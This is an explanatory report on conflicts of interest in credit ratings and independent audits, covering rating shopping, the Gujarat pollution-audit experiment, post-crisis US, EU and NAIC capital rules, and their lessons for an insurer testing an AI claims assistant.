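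Bankers shopped for ratings during the mortgage boom. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) cites the testimony of Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager who once refused a deal he thought particularly questionable. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA grades he wanted. A bank could then pay an agency a small fee to end the contract, and investors would never learn of the unfavourable opinion.

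Leniency, which economists call catering, means that a reviewer lowers its own standard to keep a client. If a single reviewer were so lenient that it missed half of all serious faults, the risk after a pass would be about 5.3%, slightly higher than with three honest reviewers and a seller who shops among them. Publishing every report would not help, because the only report would be the one that missed the fault.

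Sellers can also select what they submit. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) explains that banks arranging CDOs had free access to the rating agencies' software, so they could often predict a deal's rating before requesting it and change the deal if they disliked the result. Even if an agency then applies its usual standard and hides nothing, the deals it sees are the ones its method overrates. A reviewer can make this selection harder by keeping some of its tests secret or by choosing for itself what to examine.

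### What happened when S&P changed who paid

S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, after Moody's had already done so. Because both agencies graded many of the same bonds, the change allows an unusually clean comparison. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) studied corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors still paid S&P, it gave the same bonds lower grades than Moody's did. After S&P began charging issuers, its grades rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in the bonds would have raised both agencies' grades, so it can't explain why the gap closed.

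The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which cut the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. For a typical bond in the sample, that saved $51,000 a year in 1974. Becker and Milbourn report that in 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the value of most bond issues. On a $500 million bond, the fee would be at most $212,500, and the same rate reduction as in the 1970s would save enough interest to cover it in about five months.

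Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its grades only for bonds on which it could expect higher fees or whose issuers were less creditworthy and had more to gain. That pattern is hard to explain unless money influenced the grades. However, the comparison does not show which grades were more accurate. S&P might have been too harsh while investors were paying, and some issuers might have earned a better grade by sharing private information. The effect was also too small for the change of payer alone to explain the failures of 2007.

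### Competition for issuers' business

Politicians often proposed more competition to fix poor ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this idea by studying the growth of Fitch, the third large agency. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, so they could check whether S&P and Moody's changed their behaviour most where Fitch's share grew most.

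In those industries, S&P and Moody's gave higher grades, and the grades became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, companies with speculative grades were 7.7 times as likely as companies with investment grades to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was high.

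Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation, because S&P and Moody's rate essentially all corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. Defaults were also no harder to foresee in the industries that Fitch entered, since accounting ratios predicted them as well there as elsewhere. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition reduced the value of a good reputation. An agency has less to lose by being wrong when a new rival reduces the future profits it can expect.

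Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had also tried to account for such differences, partly by predicting Fitch's later growth from its position in 1995, so the disagreement is about method and remains open. Neither study supports the politicians' hope that another agency paid by issuers would make ratings stricter.

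### Adjustments beyond the agency's own model

Griffin and Tang looked for leniency at one of the three large rating agencies. For 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, they compared the share of each deal that the agency rated AAA with the share its own model supported. The agency had raised the AAA share in 84% of cases, and the average adjustment was 12.1 percentage points. It made the largest adjustments to deals with the smallest AAA shares under the model. In the bottom fifth of deals, it raised the share from 42.6% to 69.4%, while in the top fifth it made almost no adjustment.

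The agency later downgraded deals with large upward adjustments more than others. An adjustment isn't necessarily improper, because a good analyst may know something that a model omits. But if analysts' knowledge explained these adjustments, the deals should have done at least as well as others. Griffin and Tang also found that neither the experience of a deal's manager nor protections such as insurance explained the adjustments. In the published version of the paper, Griffin and Tang (2012) report that the adjustments grew over time.

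With Nickerson, they then asked whether competition between Moody's and S&P had caused the adjustments. In a sample of 2,790 CDOs, the AAA slices that both agencies had graded defaulted more often than those graded by only one. If both agencies had kept to their standards and banks had merely shopped for ratings, the deals that satisfied both should have been safer. Investors evidently believed they were, since they accepted lower interest on deals with two AAA grades.

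For 716 of the deals, Griffin and colleagues had the detailed assumptions of both agencies. Their estimates of how likely the underlying loans and bonds were to default differed by 30% on average, yet the agencies nearly always agreed on the final grade. When Moody's model supported an AAA slice 10% larger than S&P's model did, S&P typically adjusted its own result upwards by about 7%. When S&P's model supported the larger slice by the same margin, Moody's adjusted upwards by about 3.5%. Later, whichever agency had originally judged the assets riskier tended to downgrade the deal further.

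These are correlations, and S&P and Moody's could both have been responding to information that neither put in its model, though the later downgrades make that less likely. The insurer's earlier calculation assumed that the two tests were independent, and a second pass is strong evidence only if they are. If a second reviewer knows that the first has passed the product and that the client may leave, its agreement is much weaker evidence.

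### A rival paid by investors

Egan-Jones, a small agency, charges investors instead of issuers. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...* (2014), Xia studied how S&P's ratings changed when Egan-Jones began to cover 588 companies that S&P already rated, between 1999 and 2011. Xia estimated each company's chance of default and measured how closely S&P's ratings followed it. After Egan-Jones began coverage, S&P's ratings became three times as responsive to changes in risk, according to CFA Institute's 2014 summary of the paper. Investors also reacted more strongly when S&P downgraded a company, which suggests that the downgrades carried more information.

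S&P seems to have responded only where Egan-Jones gave a lower grade than its own. This fits Xia's explanation that a stricter public grade threatened to embarrass S&P. This was not an experiment, because Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover. But the contrast with Fitch, which unlike Egan-Jones competed for the issuers' money, is still striking.

Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither way of paying reliably produced stricter or more accurate grades. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. An outside check can apparently improve a larger agency's work without being more accurate itself, as long as it doesn't depend on the same client. Even a modest test by the insurer may help in the same way if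 the developer knows that customers run such tests and publish or share the results.

### The Gujarat pollution auditors

All of these studies rely on events that nobody designed as tests. The best experiment on who selects and pays a reviewer was run in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with high potential to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year, and a factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, randomly chosen.

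For those factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied each auditor's pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half. The other factories continued to hire their own auditors, paying about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, which means many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

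The re-checks confirmed that the ordinary reports were often false. Auditors hired by the factories reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the reported readings fell just under the limit. Across all pollutants, the share of readings that complied was 29 percentage points higher in these auditors' reports than in the re-checks. Under the new arrangement, this gap shrank by about 80%. Some firms audited factories in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new arrangement, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

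Factories in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction was about half as large.

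Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the reform contributed. The study had too few factories to test the parts separately, so every factory in the reformed group got random auditor assignment, central payment of a flat fee, and re-checks together. Assignment prevented a factory from dismissing a strict auditor, the fee covered the cost of doing the work, and re-checks increased the risk of being caught. The parts also depend on one another. An auditor with an assigned client and a generous fee might still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings, and re-checks might achieve little if factories could keep hiring auditors known for leniency.

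The bonus for accuracy started later, at the beginning of the second year, which provides some evidence about its effect. Auditors in the reformed group reported sharply higher pollution as soon as it began. But the researchers introduced it for the whole group at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed.

The result may not carry over fully to credit ratings or AI models. An engineer can measure a chimney again ten days later, whereas a bond may take years to default. Some claims about a model can also be rechecked quickly. If a vendor gives an insurer its results on 1,000 sample claims, the insurer can rerun a random 200 of them, even if the vendor paid for the original test. The experiment does not show that re-checks alone would be enough, but they are the part of the reform that a single customer can copy.

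### The case for letting issuers pay

Supporters of the issuer-pays model argue mainly that reputation keeps agencies honest, because an agency whose AAA bonds keep defaulting will eventually be unable to sell its ratings. History gives this argument some support, since the model caused little obvious trouble between 1970 and 1999. A presentation published by Competition Policy International attributes this partly to the agencies' concern for their reputations and partly to the fact that they served thousands of issuers, so losing one displeased company did not matter much. Far fewer banks arranged the mortgage securities, and an agency that lost one of them would have lost many deals. A reviewer of AI models that had only a few possible clients would have the same problem, whatever its reputation.

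A stronger argument for having issuers pay is that grades can be published more widely. Mandel observes that an agency paid by issuers can release its grades to everyone, and academics, journalists and rival analysts can look for mistakes. If only subscribers saw the grades, small investors would go without, and outsiders would find it harder to measure the agency's record. Bongaerts's mathematical model in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (2019) also shows that investor-paid agencies can produce more accurate grades and still fail to take over the market, partly because other investors use their grades without paying.

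Investors who pay for ratings may also want biased ones. Before buying a bond, they benefit from a harsh grade, which lowers its price. Afterwards, they may want the slow downgrades and generous grades discussed earlier. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that paid more interest, which would suit a fund or insurer seeking high returns within its investment rules. In 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for falsely stating that it did not know its subscribers' positions. Its staff knew some clients' holdings, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018). American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* also raises the concern that large subscribers could have too much influence.

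*Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) raises a different objection, that removing a bad incentive doesn't create competence. After mid-2007 banks almost stopped issuing subprime mortgage securities, so S&P could no longer win new fees by rating them generously. In July 2008, analysts at the bank UBS listed 257 subprime bonds that they expected to lose everything, and all of them eventually did. At the time, S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade. Lucas concludes that S&P had become poor at credit analysis after decades of not needing to be good at it. That is possible, but S&P may also have been reluctant to admit earlier mistakes or to set off more forced sales. Lucas had also written some of the UBS research, so the paper is partly a rival's assessment of S&P. The case is still a useful warning to firms that assume an independent reviewer must be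 competent.

### What disclosure and rotation achieved

US regulators relied heavily on disclosure and internal controls. An SEC rule made issuers of structured securities share their data with agencies they had not hired, so that those agencies could publish second opinions. Few agencies did, since nobody was paying them, and GlobalCapital's *Dealers should pay for credit ratings* calls the rule "a damp squib". Agencies had long had policies to keep analysts out of fee discussions, but according to Bush, SEC examiners found in 2008 that some had let key people in the rating process take part anyway.

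Congress sought a more direct remedy in 2010, when it asked the SEC to develop a system for assigning rating agencies to new structured securities. The SEC studied the idea but had not introduced a system when Bush wrote in 2022. Mandel objects that an agency with guaranteed work would have little reason to do it well, and that officials would have to decide which agencies were good enough to stay on the list. In Gujarat, re-checks and bonuses addressed the problem of effort, but they would be harder to use for bonds because regulators might need a whole credit cycle to learn which agencies' ratings were accurate.

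The European Union let issuers keep paying for ratings, but it required some of them to change agencies periodically and required two ratings for structured products. Bush considers both rules practical ways to reduce the conflict, but there are reasons for doubt. Gujarat's old system barred an auditor from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the reports were still false because the factory also chose the next auditor. Requiring two ratings makes it harder to hide an unfavourable one, but most AAA CDOs already had ratings from both Moody's and S&P before the crash. A firm that wants a second opinion should choose the reviewer itself and withhold the first reviewer's conclusion from the second until the second has reached its own.

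## What replaced credit ratings in bank rules

Rules can require banks to act on a rating even if someone other than the issuer pays for it, so after the crisis regulators also tried to remove ratings from the rules. Banks then needed another way to decide which bonds were safe enough to buy, and supervisors needed another way to decide how much capital each bond required.

### The 2010 principles

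The Financial Stability Board (FSB)'s *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (October 2010) asked regulators to remove credit rating agencies' grades from laws and standards wherever possible, but only once they had an alternative they could introduce safely. Rules that made investors react automatically to ratings were the most urgent. The FSB expected the work to take years, partly because it believed official use of ratings had weakened firms' own ability to judge credit.

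Firms could keep using ratings as one input. The FSB accepted that agencies spare smaller investors the cost of research and give all investors a figure to compare with their own. But a firm that used a rating remained fully responsible for its decision. How much work it was expected to do depended on its size and the importance of the investment. Large banks were to assess everything they held, while a small bank could concentrate on the holdings that would materially affect its results, as long as it understood the credit risks of its balance sheet as a whole. Investment managers were not to invest in products they could not analyse properly.

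The FSB also wanted banks to publish the share of their portfolio that they had not assessed themselves. An insurer could likewise track the share of its AI tools that nobody in the firm has tested, so that its managers know how far they depend on developers. A claims assistant that can cost a claimant money needs thorough local validation, while a tool that tidies internal emails may need only a quick check.

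A firm's own assessment can be biased too. The FSB told supervisors to guard against "upward biases in firms' internal ratings", because a bank that can hold less capital against an asset it grades highly has much the same motive to inflate the grade as an issuer. The insurer has a similar problem if the team that built the assistant also chooses the test cases and marks the answers, so someone with no stake in the launch should do the marking.

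### Section 939A and the new test for "investment grade"

The US Congress had already gone further, requiring federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules without the FSB's qualifier "wherever possible". Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, gave the agencies a year to review their rules for such references. Each agency then had to replace them with whatever standard of creditworthiness it considered appropriate.

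Bank supervisors disliked the ban. Wilson (2011), then chief national bank examiner at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), told a congressional subcommittee that it "goes further than is reasonably necessary". He would have preferred to ban only undue or exclusive reliance on ratings. A substitute had to measure risk well, keep up with changes and lead different banks to the same answer about the same asset, yet be simple enough for a small bank to use. These aims conflict. Requiring the same capital for every company loan is simple, but it rewards banks for choosing riskier borrowers who pay more interest. The rule reflects risk better if each bank makes its own estimate, but then two banks may disagree about the same borrower. Small banks also said they would have to hire outside vendors, whose services would probably resemble credit ratings. A deployer that hires a testing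 firm because it cannot test a model itself may likewise end up relying on that firm instead of the developer.

Under the OCC's old rule on banks' investments, a bond counted as investment grade if two recognised agencies had placed it in their top four categories, or if the only agency to rate it had done so. *Alternatives to the Use of External Credit Ratings*, the rule the OCC completed in 2012, instead requires the issuer to have "an adequate capacity to meet financial commitments" for as long as the investment is expected to last. The bank must determine that the risk of default is low and that it can expect full and timely repayment.

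A bank must check larger or more complex investments more carefully, even if their credit quality seems very high. During the boom, a high grade had been a reason to look less closely, as Citigroup's chief executive admitted. Banks may still use ratings and other outside analysis, including an agency's projections of how a security would perform in a downturn, but a grade in the top four categories is no longer enough on its own. The OCC also applied the new test to securities that banks already owned. Some of these would not mature for 30 years, so an exemption would have let banks hold them for decades without a fresh assessment.

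The OCC said that it did not intend to substantially change the standard. It had always told banks not to rely solely on ratings, so it expected most of them to have suitable checks in place. On similar grounds, it certified that the rule would have no significant economic impact on a substantial number of the 883 small institutions affected. Yet in the same document it acknowledged that banks owned many securities "purchased with heavy reliance on credit ratings". Such reliance suggests that the banks had not been making the checks. The OCC's earlier guidance had therefore failed, and there was little reason to expect better results from repeating it. The Comptroller had made much the same demand in the 1936 speech.

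The rule changed a bank's legal position. Two credit ratings were once enough to meet the definition, but an examiner can now ask for the bank's reasoning. The effect depends on whether examiners ask and what they accept, since a bank could copy a rating agency's report into its own file and call it due diligence. An insurer could do the same with an AI developer's system card. A useful check is whether anything in the file could have led the firm to disagree with the agency or developer.

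### A formula for securitisations

A bank cannot use a verbal test to calculate how much capital to hold. For securitisations, which are sliced pools of loans, US regulators replaced ratings with a formula. The eCFR's *Simplified supervisory formula approach (SSFA) and the gross-up approach* gives the version for banks supervised by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits.

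The formula produces a risk weight, which determines how much capital a holding needs. At the basic requirement of 8%, a $100 million holding with a risk weight of 100% needs $8 million of capital. With the maximum weight of 1,250%, it needs the full $100 million. The formula has five inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| KG | Average capital requirement of the loans in the pool, as a fraction; 0.08 if their average risk weight is 100% |
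| W | Share of the pool that is at least 90 days overdue, in default, in foreclosure or in similar trouble |
| A | Share of the pool that must be lost before the slice starts to lose money |
| D | Share of the pool at which losses wipe out the slice |
| p | A number set by regulators: 0.5 for most securitisations, 1.5 for those built from other securitisations, such as mortgage CDOs |

The bank first adjusts the pool's capital requirement for loans in trouble:

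KA = (1 − W) × KG + 0.5 × W

KA is the adjusted requirement. The healthy loans keep their ordinary requirement, and each dollar of troubled loans needs 50 cents. If the whole slice lies below KA, its risk weight is 1,250%. If it lies above KA, the bank calculates:

a = −1 / (p × KA)

u = D − KA

l = A − KA

K = (e^(a × u) − e^(a × l)) / (a × (u − l))

risk weight = 1,250% × K, with a minimum of 20%

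Here K is the share of the holding that the bank must cover with capital, u and l are the distances from KA to the top and bottom of the slice, a sets how quickly the requirement falls with distance, and e is the constant 2.718. The formula in effect divides the slice into thin layers and averages their capital requirements to get K. A layer at KA needs capital equal to its full value, and the requirement shrinks exponentially for layers further up. A larger p makes it shrink more slowly. A slice that straddles KA gets a weighted average of the treatments for slices above and below KA.

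Suppose a bank holds a $100 million slice of a $1 billion pool that bears losses between 15% and 25% of the pool. KG is 0.08, p is 0.5 and no loans are in trouble. Then KA is 0.08, a is −25, u is 0.17 and l is 0.07. The bottom layer of the slice needs capital of 17.4% of its value and the top layer 1.4%. The average across the whole slice, K, is 0.0638, so the risk weight is about 80%.

If 10% of the pool falls seriously behind on payments, KA rises to 0.122 and a becomes −16.4. The capital requirement is now 63.2% for the bottom layer and 12.3% for the top layer. K is 0.3106, so the risk weight is about 388%.

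| Loans in trouble | KA | Risk weight | Capital for the $100 million slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.080 | 80% | $6.4 million |
| 5% | 0.101 | 206% | $16.5 million |
| 10% | 0.122 | 388% | $31.1 million |

The example slightly understates the increase. Dodd Frank Update, a trade publication, notes that KG itself includes past-due loans. If those loans had a risk weight of 150%, KG would rise to 0.084 and the final risk weight to about 424%.

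The formula has advantages over a rating. No issuer pays for the result, any bank with the data can reproduce it, and required capital rises gradually as loans go bad instead of jumping on the day of a downgrade. But all the banks that hold the slice need more capital at about the same time, so they may still try to sell at once.

A bank that lacks the data must use the maximum weight of 1,250%. Smaller banks without large trading businesses can instead use the gross-up approach, which treats a bank as if it also held its share of all the safer slices above its own. In the example, the bank would need $68 million of capital to cover $850 million of loans, compared with $6.4 million under the formula. Either way, a bank without the data has to hold more capital. An AI deployer usually faces no similar penalty for failing to find out which version of a model the developer tested.

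The formula also has no input for how likely the loans are to fail together. Misjudging that likelihood was the central mistake in the AAA grades on CDOs. A pool of mortgages from a single town can produce the same five numbers as a pool from all over the country. The formula reflects lending standards only crudely, through KG. Under the current rules every company loan has a risk weight of 100%, so a pool of loans to strong companies gets the same KG as a pool of loans to weak ones.

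The formula also reacts late. A missed payment normally counts only after 90 days, and the bank's data may be up to 91 days old, so a borrower could stop paying about six months before the bank's capital requirement changed. A new pool of recklessly made loans can have none in trouble yet.

The formula often makes no difference to the capital required for the safest slices, where the agencies awarded most of their AAA grades. In the example, the slice bearing all losses above 25% would get a risk weight of about 1% if no loans were in trouble and 12% if a tenth were. Both are below the 20% minimum, so the bank holds $1.6 million in capital for each $100 million either way, the same amount Basel II required for an AAA mortgage security.

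### Making the agencies liable

Congress also tried to make rating agencies legally liable for their ratings. Under US securities law, an issuer that quotes an expert's opinion in its registered offering documents needs the expert's consent. The expert is then liable to investors if the opinion proves materially misleading, unless it can show that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds for the opinion. An SEC rule had exempted recognised rating agencies from this liability since the early 1980s. Section 939G of the Dodd-Frank Act ended the exemption in July 2010.

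The large agencies refused to let issuers cite their ratings. A company selling ordinary bonds could leave the rating out of its documents, but another SEC rule required issuers of asset-backed securities to disclose any rating on which the sale depended. Those issuers could not do so without the agency's consent, so public offerings stalled.

Ford Motor Credit, which packages car loans into securities, asked the SEC for help. On 22 July 2010, SEC staff replied that they would not recommend enforcement action if issuers omitted the ratings. They granted this relief for six months, then extended it indefinitely in November. The new liability removed ratings from the offering documents, but the agencies kept rating the securities and investors kept using the ratings.

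The agencies may have refused because they had little confidence in their work, but a careful forecaster might also refuse open-ended liability, since even a reasonable forecast can be wrong and expensive to defend. The SEC had little bargaining power while its own rule still required the ratings. If a deployer asks a developer to guarantee a system card's conclusions, the developer may refuse or make the next card vaguer. The deployer might do better to ask for a guarantee of facts within the developer's control, such as which version it tested and whether it has disclosed all the results.

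### Europe kept the ratings

The European Union kept ratings in its bank capital rules and concentrated on regulating the agencies. A 2009 regulation requires agencies to register, and since 2011 the European Securities and Markets Authority has supervised them directly and can fine them. A 2013 law added the rotation and double-rating requirements described earlier. It also let investors and issuers claim damages from an agency that broke the rules intentionally or through gross negligence, if the breach affected a rating.

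The 2013 law also required financial firms to make their own credit assessments. It set a target of 2020 for deleting ratings from EU rules, provided that suitable alternatives existed by then. The rules still use ratings. A European bank using the standard approach gives a loan to an AAA company a risk weight of 20%, a loan to an A company 50% and a loan to an unrated company 100%. This distinguishes between borrowers far better than the single weight of 100% in American rules, but a bank's capital requirement still depends on a rating agency's opinion, which the borrower usually paid for.

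International standards that the Basel Committee agreed in 2017 offer a sensible compromise for countries that keep ratings in their bank rules. A bank must do its own analysis of the borrower. If it finds more risk than the rating implies, it must use a risk weight at least one step higher, but it can never use its analysis to justify a lower one. The rule takes account of the bank's judgement without letting the bank benefit from optimism. The insurer could adopt a similar rule, under which its own tests can lead it to restrict the assistant more than the developer's conditions of use require, but never to relax those conditions.

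### Did reliance fall?

An interim Financial Stability Board peer review found that the United States had "moved the furthest in removing hard-wiring of ratings", according to Investment Executive, a Canadian trade publication. The EU had also made significant progress, but most other places had been slower. The review also found that regulators struggled to identify good alternatives and that smaller firms had trouble developing their own assessments.

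This is good evidence about the rules but weak evidence about how banks behave. Anyone can check whether a regulation still mentions ratings, but it is much harder to find out whether a bank's analysts would buy a bond that an agency rated poorly, or refuse one that it rated highly. Private contracts and investment policies can also keep ratings in use after regulators have removed them from the rules. The FSB had asked firms to stop using downgrades as automatic triggers for large collateral calls, but its principles did not bind them.

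US regulators still use some outside grades. For loans to foreign banks, the current capital rule relies partly on country risk classifications from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). No borrower pays for these classifications, which avoids one problem with credit ratings, but the OECD designed them to help governments price export credit, not to set bank capital requirements.

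### The 2026 capital proposals

In March 2026, US regulators proposed giving banks' own grades a larger role. Billingsley (2026) told the FDIC's board in *Regulatory Capital Rule* that the largest banks could use a lower risk weight for companies that their internal rating systems classed as investment grade, subject to certain criteria. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* gives the lower weight as 65% and reports the regulators' estimate that about 53% of the corporate exposures on the balance sheets of the biggest, globally important banks would qualify.

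At the basic 8% requirement, a bank would need $5.2 million of capital instead of $8 million for a $100 million loan to such a company. This resembles Partnoy's regulatory licence, except that the bank would issue it to itself. A bank with $100 billion of company loans could reduce its required capital by $140 million by reclassifying 5% of them as investment grade. The FSB warned of this upward bias in 2010.

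There are some protections. A bank loses its own money if it lends to companies that fail, and supervisors can compare different banks' grades for the same borrower. The proposal would also stop the largest banks from using internal models in one of their two capital calculations for credit risk, though a bank could still influence which weight applied to a company.

Smaller banks would benefit less. The companion proposal from the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2026), would reduce their risk weight for company loans from 100% to 95%. They could choose the large banks' framework instead, but would have to accept its other requirements.

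The securitisation formula would survive in a similar form. The law firm Mayer Brown welcomes the decision to keep p at 0.5 in its summary, *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). An abandoned 2023 proposal would have raised p to 1.0. In the earlier example with no loans in trouble, that change alone would have raised the risk weight from about 80% to 297%. The formula's results depend heavily on a number that regulators chose, even though the formula looks objective.

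The 2026 proposals would also cut the minimum risk weight for most securitisations from 20% to 15%. Banks would then have to hold $1.2 million of capital for each $100 million of the safest slices, less than Basel II required for slices rated AAA. Regulators took comments until 18 June 2026, and Mayer Brown expected them to complete the rules later in the year.

Finally, the proposals would abolish the gross-up approach. A small bank without the data for the formula would have to hold $100 million of capital against the $100 million slice in the example, up from $68 million. Few banks would buy the slice on those terms, which would enforce the FSB's advice to avoid products they cannot analyse.

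## Insurers' use of ratings after the 2009 reform

Congress made US bank supervisors remove credit ratings from their rules, but insurance regulators could keep them. The states supervise insurers and coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In 2009 the NAIC stopped using ratings for mortgage securities and bought loss estimates from outside firms instead. It kept ratings for most other bonds, and insurers have since bought hundreds of billions of dollars of bonds whose ratings are not public.

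The insurers in both episodes are investors. They put customers' premiums into bonds until claims fall due.

### From a rating to a capital charge

Since 2004, insurers have not had to submit a bond to the NAIC's own analysts, the Securities Valuation Office, if a recognised agency has rated it (NAIC, *Rating Agencies*, 2024). The NAIC automatically converts the rating into its own grade, called a designation. Each designation has a percentage charge, which the insurer multiplies by the bond's value in its accounts, known as the carrying value.

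Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, give the charges that applied to life insurers until 2021:

| Rating | Charge | Capital for a bond carried at $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| AAA to A− | 0.39% | $0.39 million |
| BBB+ to BBB− | 1.26% | $1.26 million |
| BB+ to BB− | 4.46% | $4.46 million |
| B+ to B− | 9.70% | $9.70 million |
| CCC+ to CCC− | 22.31% | $22.31 million |
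| CC and below | 30.00% | $30.00 million |

An insurer's total requirement is less than the sum of its charges, because the formula gives a discount for diversification.

### Loss estimates in place of ratings

The mass downgrades of mortgage securities threatened to increase insurers' capital requirements when many were losing money and struggling to raise capital. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, calculate that under the old rules, insurers would have needed four times as much capital for these securities in 2009 as in 2008.

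The NAIC said it dropped the ratings because they were inaccurate. It hired two investment managers to estimate losses instead. PIMCO began covering securities backed by home loans at the end of 2009, and BlackRock began covering those backed by commercial property loans a year later. The reform did not cover securities from government-backed agencies. The regulators chose and paid both firms, so issuers had no power over them. PIMCO and BlackRock also traded bonds themselves and might have gained by biasing their estimates, but Becker and colleagues found no unusual pattern when they compared the estimates with the firms' holdings and trades.

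For each security, the firm estimated what share of the principal investors should expect to lose. The NAIC compared this estimate with the price at which each insurer carried the security:

I = 1 − E

g = (B − I) / B

E is the expected loss and B is the carrying price, both as fractions of face value. I is what the NAIC called the intrinsic price, and g is the gap that determined the charge. Suppose a security has a face value of $100 million and an expected loss of 12%, so its intrinsic price is 0.88. A life insurer's capital requirement then depended heavily on the carrying value (the charges at the time differed slightly from those in the first table):

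| Carrying value | Gap | Charge | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 12% | 10% | $10 million |
| $90 million | 2.2% | 1.3% | $1.2 million |
| $85 million | below zero | 0.4% | $0.3 million |

This is partly reasonable, because an insurer that carries the security at $85 million has already recorded a $15 million loss, more than the $12 million expected. But capital is supposed to cover unexpected losses. If the security eventually loses 30% of its face value, this insurer will lose another $15 million, having set aside $0.3 million. The old rule would have required about $8.5 million for a B rating.

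Most holdings resembled the last row of the table. Accounting rules made insurers carry most of these securities at market value, which averaged 81% of face value, below the average intrinsic price of 86%. The typical security therefore needed almost no capital. Becker and colleagues put the total relief at over $18 billion by 2010. In *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, Becker and Opp (2013) estimate that insurers needed $3.73 billion in capital for mortgage securities in 2012, compared with $19.36 billion if the NAIC had kept the ratings.

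The NAIC removed issuers' influence over how risk was judged, but it used the new loss estimates badly. Even if every estimate had been accurate, the rule would have left insurers with too little capital for a bad year. A deployer could make the same mistake with a sound evaluation. Suppose an independent tester correctly estimates that a claims assistant will make $200,000 of wrong payments in an average year. If the insurer sets aside only $200,000, it will not have enough for a year in which the assistant misreads the same exclusion in every flood claim.

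### Whether the capital relief changed what insurers held

Before the reform, a downgrade raised an insurer's capital charge and made the insurer more likely to sell the bond. Afterwards, insurers became less likely to sell downgraded mortgage securities, while their response to downgrades of other bonds did not weaken. High-yield (speculative-grade) securities rose from 22% of insurers' mortgage securities in 2009 to 34% in 2015, but stayed at about 5% of their other bonds. By 2015, mortgage securities made up only about 8% of insurers' bonds but 40% of their high-yield bonds.

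Insurers might have kept these securities anyway, hoping prices would recover. To isolate the effect of the capital rule, Becker and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. A life insurer's charge jumped from 1.3% to 4.6% when the gap reached 2.95%. A holding with a gap of 2.9% is almost the same as one with a gap of 3.0%, so if insurers sell noticeably more of the holdings at 3.0%, the higher charge is probably the reason. Two insurers could hold the same security on opposite sides of a cutoff because they had bought it at different prices.

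When a holding crossed a cutoff, life insurers became 1.2 to 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell it, depending on the cutoff. When Becker and colleagues compared only holdings of the same security, a much stricter test, the effect remained clear at two of the five cutoffs. Property and casualty insurers responded at only one cutoff, perhaps because their capital requirements depend more on the policies they write than on their investments.

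This is good evidence that capital charges influenced sales, but only for holdings near the cutoffs. The typical mortgage security was below all of them, so the design can't show how much of the 40% was due to the reform.

The relief may have prevented forced sales in a falling market. But the NAIC also applied it to securities issued after the crisis, which insurers had no need to buy. Insurers' share of new high-yield mortgage securities then rose by 4.6 percentage points relative to their share of other new mortgage securities. Large life insurers benefited most. Becker and colleagues suggest that these firms' influence over regulators may help explain the reform's design, though they do not claim to have tested this.

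### Ratings that the market cannot see

For most other bonds, the NAIC kept ratings and made small differences between them matter more. Under the six-category system, an insurer could buy an A− bond instead of an AAA one and earn more interest without needing more capital. At the end of 2021, the NAIC began using 20 categories, which lowered the capital charge for an AAA bond to 0.16% and raised it for an A− bond to 1.02%. An insurer with many A− bonds could reduce its capital requirement by buying safer bonds or by finding an agency that would give similar bonds higher ratings.

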